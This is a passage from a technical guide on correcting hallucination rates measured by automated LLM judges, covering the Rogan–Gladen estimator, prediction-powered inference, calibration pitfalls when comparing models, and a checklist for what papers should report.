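A developer who knows *s* and *f* can correct the measured rate with the formula for *u* at the start of this section. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it with a confidence interval that accounts for the size of the audit set.

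For a measured rate of 6.9%, with *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.40, the correction gives

(0.069 − 0.01) / 0.59 = 10%

The accuracy of the result depends on the estimates of *s* and *f*. An audit that puts *f* between 0.29 and 0.51 leaves *u* between 8.4% and 12.3%. Small errors in *s* matter even more, because most claims are supported. The corrected rate falls to 8.4% if *s* is really 0.98 and to 3.5% if it is 0.95. An estimate of 0.92 would give an impossible negative rate.

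A developer who has audited a sample of the same output doesn't need the formula. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, scaling up the samples of passed and flagged claims gave an estimate of 996 unsupported claims, so *u* is about 10.0%. The formula is useful when *s* and *f* come from an older audit, but it then assumes that neither has changed since.

Prediction-powered inference combines a random audit sample with the checker's labels on everything else. In this section's terms, the estimate is

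*û* = *u*ₐ + *λ*(*r* − *r*ₐ)

where *u*ₐ is the unsupported share of the audit sample according to annotators, *r*ₐ is the share of the same sample that the checker flags, and *r* is the share that it flags overall. The weight *λ* sets how much the checker's labels count.

Suppose annotators find that 11% of 500 audited claims are unsupported. The checker flags 7.6% of those claims but only 6.9% of the full set, so the sample probably contains a slightly larger share of unsupported claims than the full set. With *s* and *f* as above, the best *λ* is about 0.83 and the estimate is 11% − 0.83 × 0.7% = 10.4%. If the full set is very large, 500 labels combined with the checker give as precise an estimate as almost 1,000 labels would without it. With a poor checker, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

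Godbole and Jia tested simpler corrections on the four parts of RAGTruth. They calibrated the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on one model's output and applied that calibration to the output of the other five. The table gives the average error in the estimated rate, in percentage points.

| Source of the text | No correction | Correction from *s* and *f* | Threshold set for zero bias | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
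|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Text from business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Correcting with *s* and *f* made three of the four estimates worse, partly because some models made few unsupported claims, which left little data for estimating *f*. When the calibration came from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the fewest errors, the average error on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries reached 65.6 points. Godbole and Jia therefore advise against calibrating on the best model.

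Setting the threshold for zero bias worked best. At this threshold, false alarms and wrong passes are equal in number on the calibration data, so they cancel out in the hallucination rate. This makes the rate more accurate, but not necessarily the labels. It can also fail for a model with a very different *u*, since the balance between the two errors depends on *u*.

### Comparing corrected models

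Correcting two models' rates with the same estimate of *f* can make the comparison between them worse. The system that invents numbers has a measured rate of 10.4%, and the one that copies wrong cells has a measured rate of 2.9%. An audit set with equal numbers of unsupported claims from both would give an average *f* of 0.425. Using that average changes the rates to 16.6% and 3.4%, which widens the gap from 7.5 to 13.3 points, although the true rates are equal.

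In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were correct. This tests accuracy rather than grounding, but the formulas are the same. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
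|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw labels from the judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw labels put Qwen ahead and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The corrected estimate's 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, did not reveal the problem. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with *s* − *f* at 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error.

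Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. This method normally needs human labels for each model. Fiedler shows that if models share labels, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator and has the same weakness.

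Fiedler proposes checking whether *s* − *f* differs between models before sharing a calibration. Passing this check isn't enough, because in maths the 95% interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still failed. Different values of *s* and *f* can also give the same difference. On TofuEval-MediaSum, *s* − *f* was 0.37 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.38 for the small MiniCheck, but their average rates were 11% and 32%. If one checker's rates varied like that between two models, comparing *s* − *f* would not reveal it.

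### What a paper should report

Fiedler's checklist covers the method of correction, the calibration, the judge's error rates and the confidence intervals. For a study based on a grounding check, a paper should report:

- whether the rate counts claims or whole responses, and how many refusals and unchecked claims it leaves out
- the raw rate and the corrected rate, with the method of correction
- *s* and *f* separately for each model, with intervals and the number of human labels behind them
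- whether the models share an audit set, and the evidence that the checker treats their output alike
- intervals that include the uncertainty from the audit as well as from the test questions
- for comparisons on the same questions, intervals that keep each pair of answers together when resampling

If *s* − *f* is small, or *f* clearly differs between the models, the paper should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the best result.
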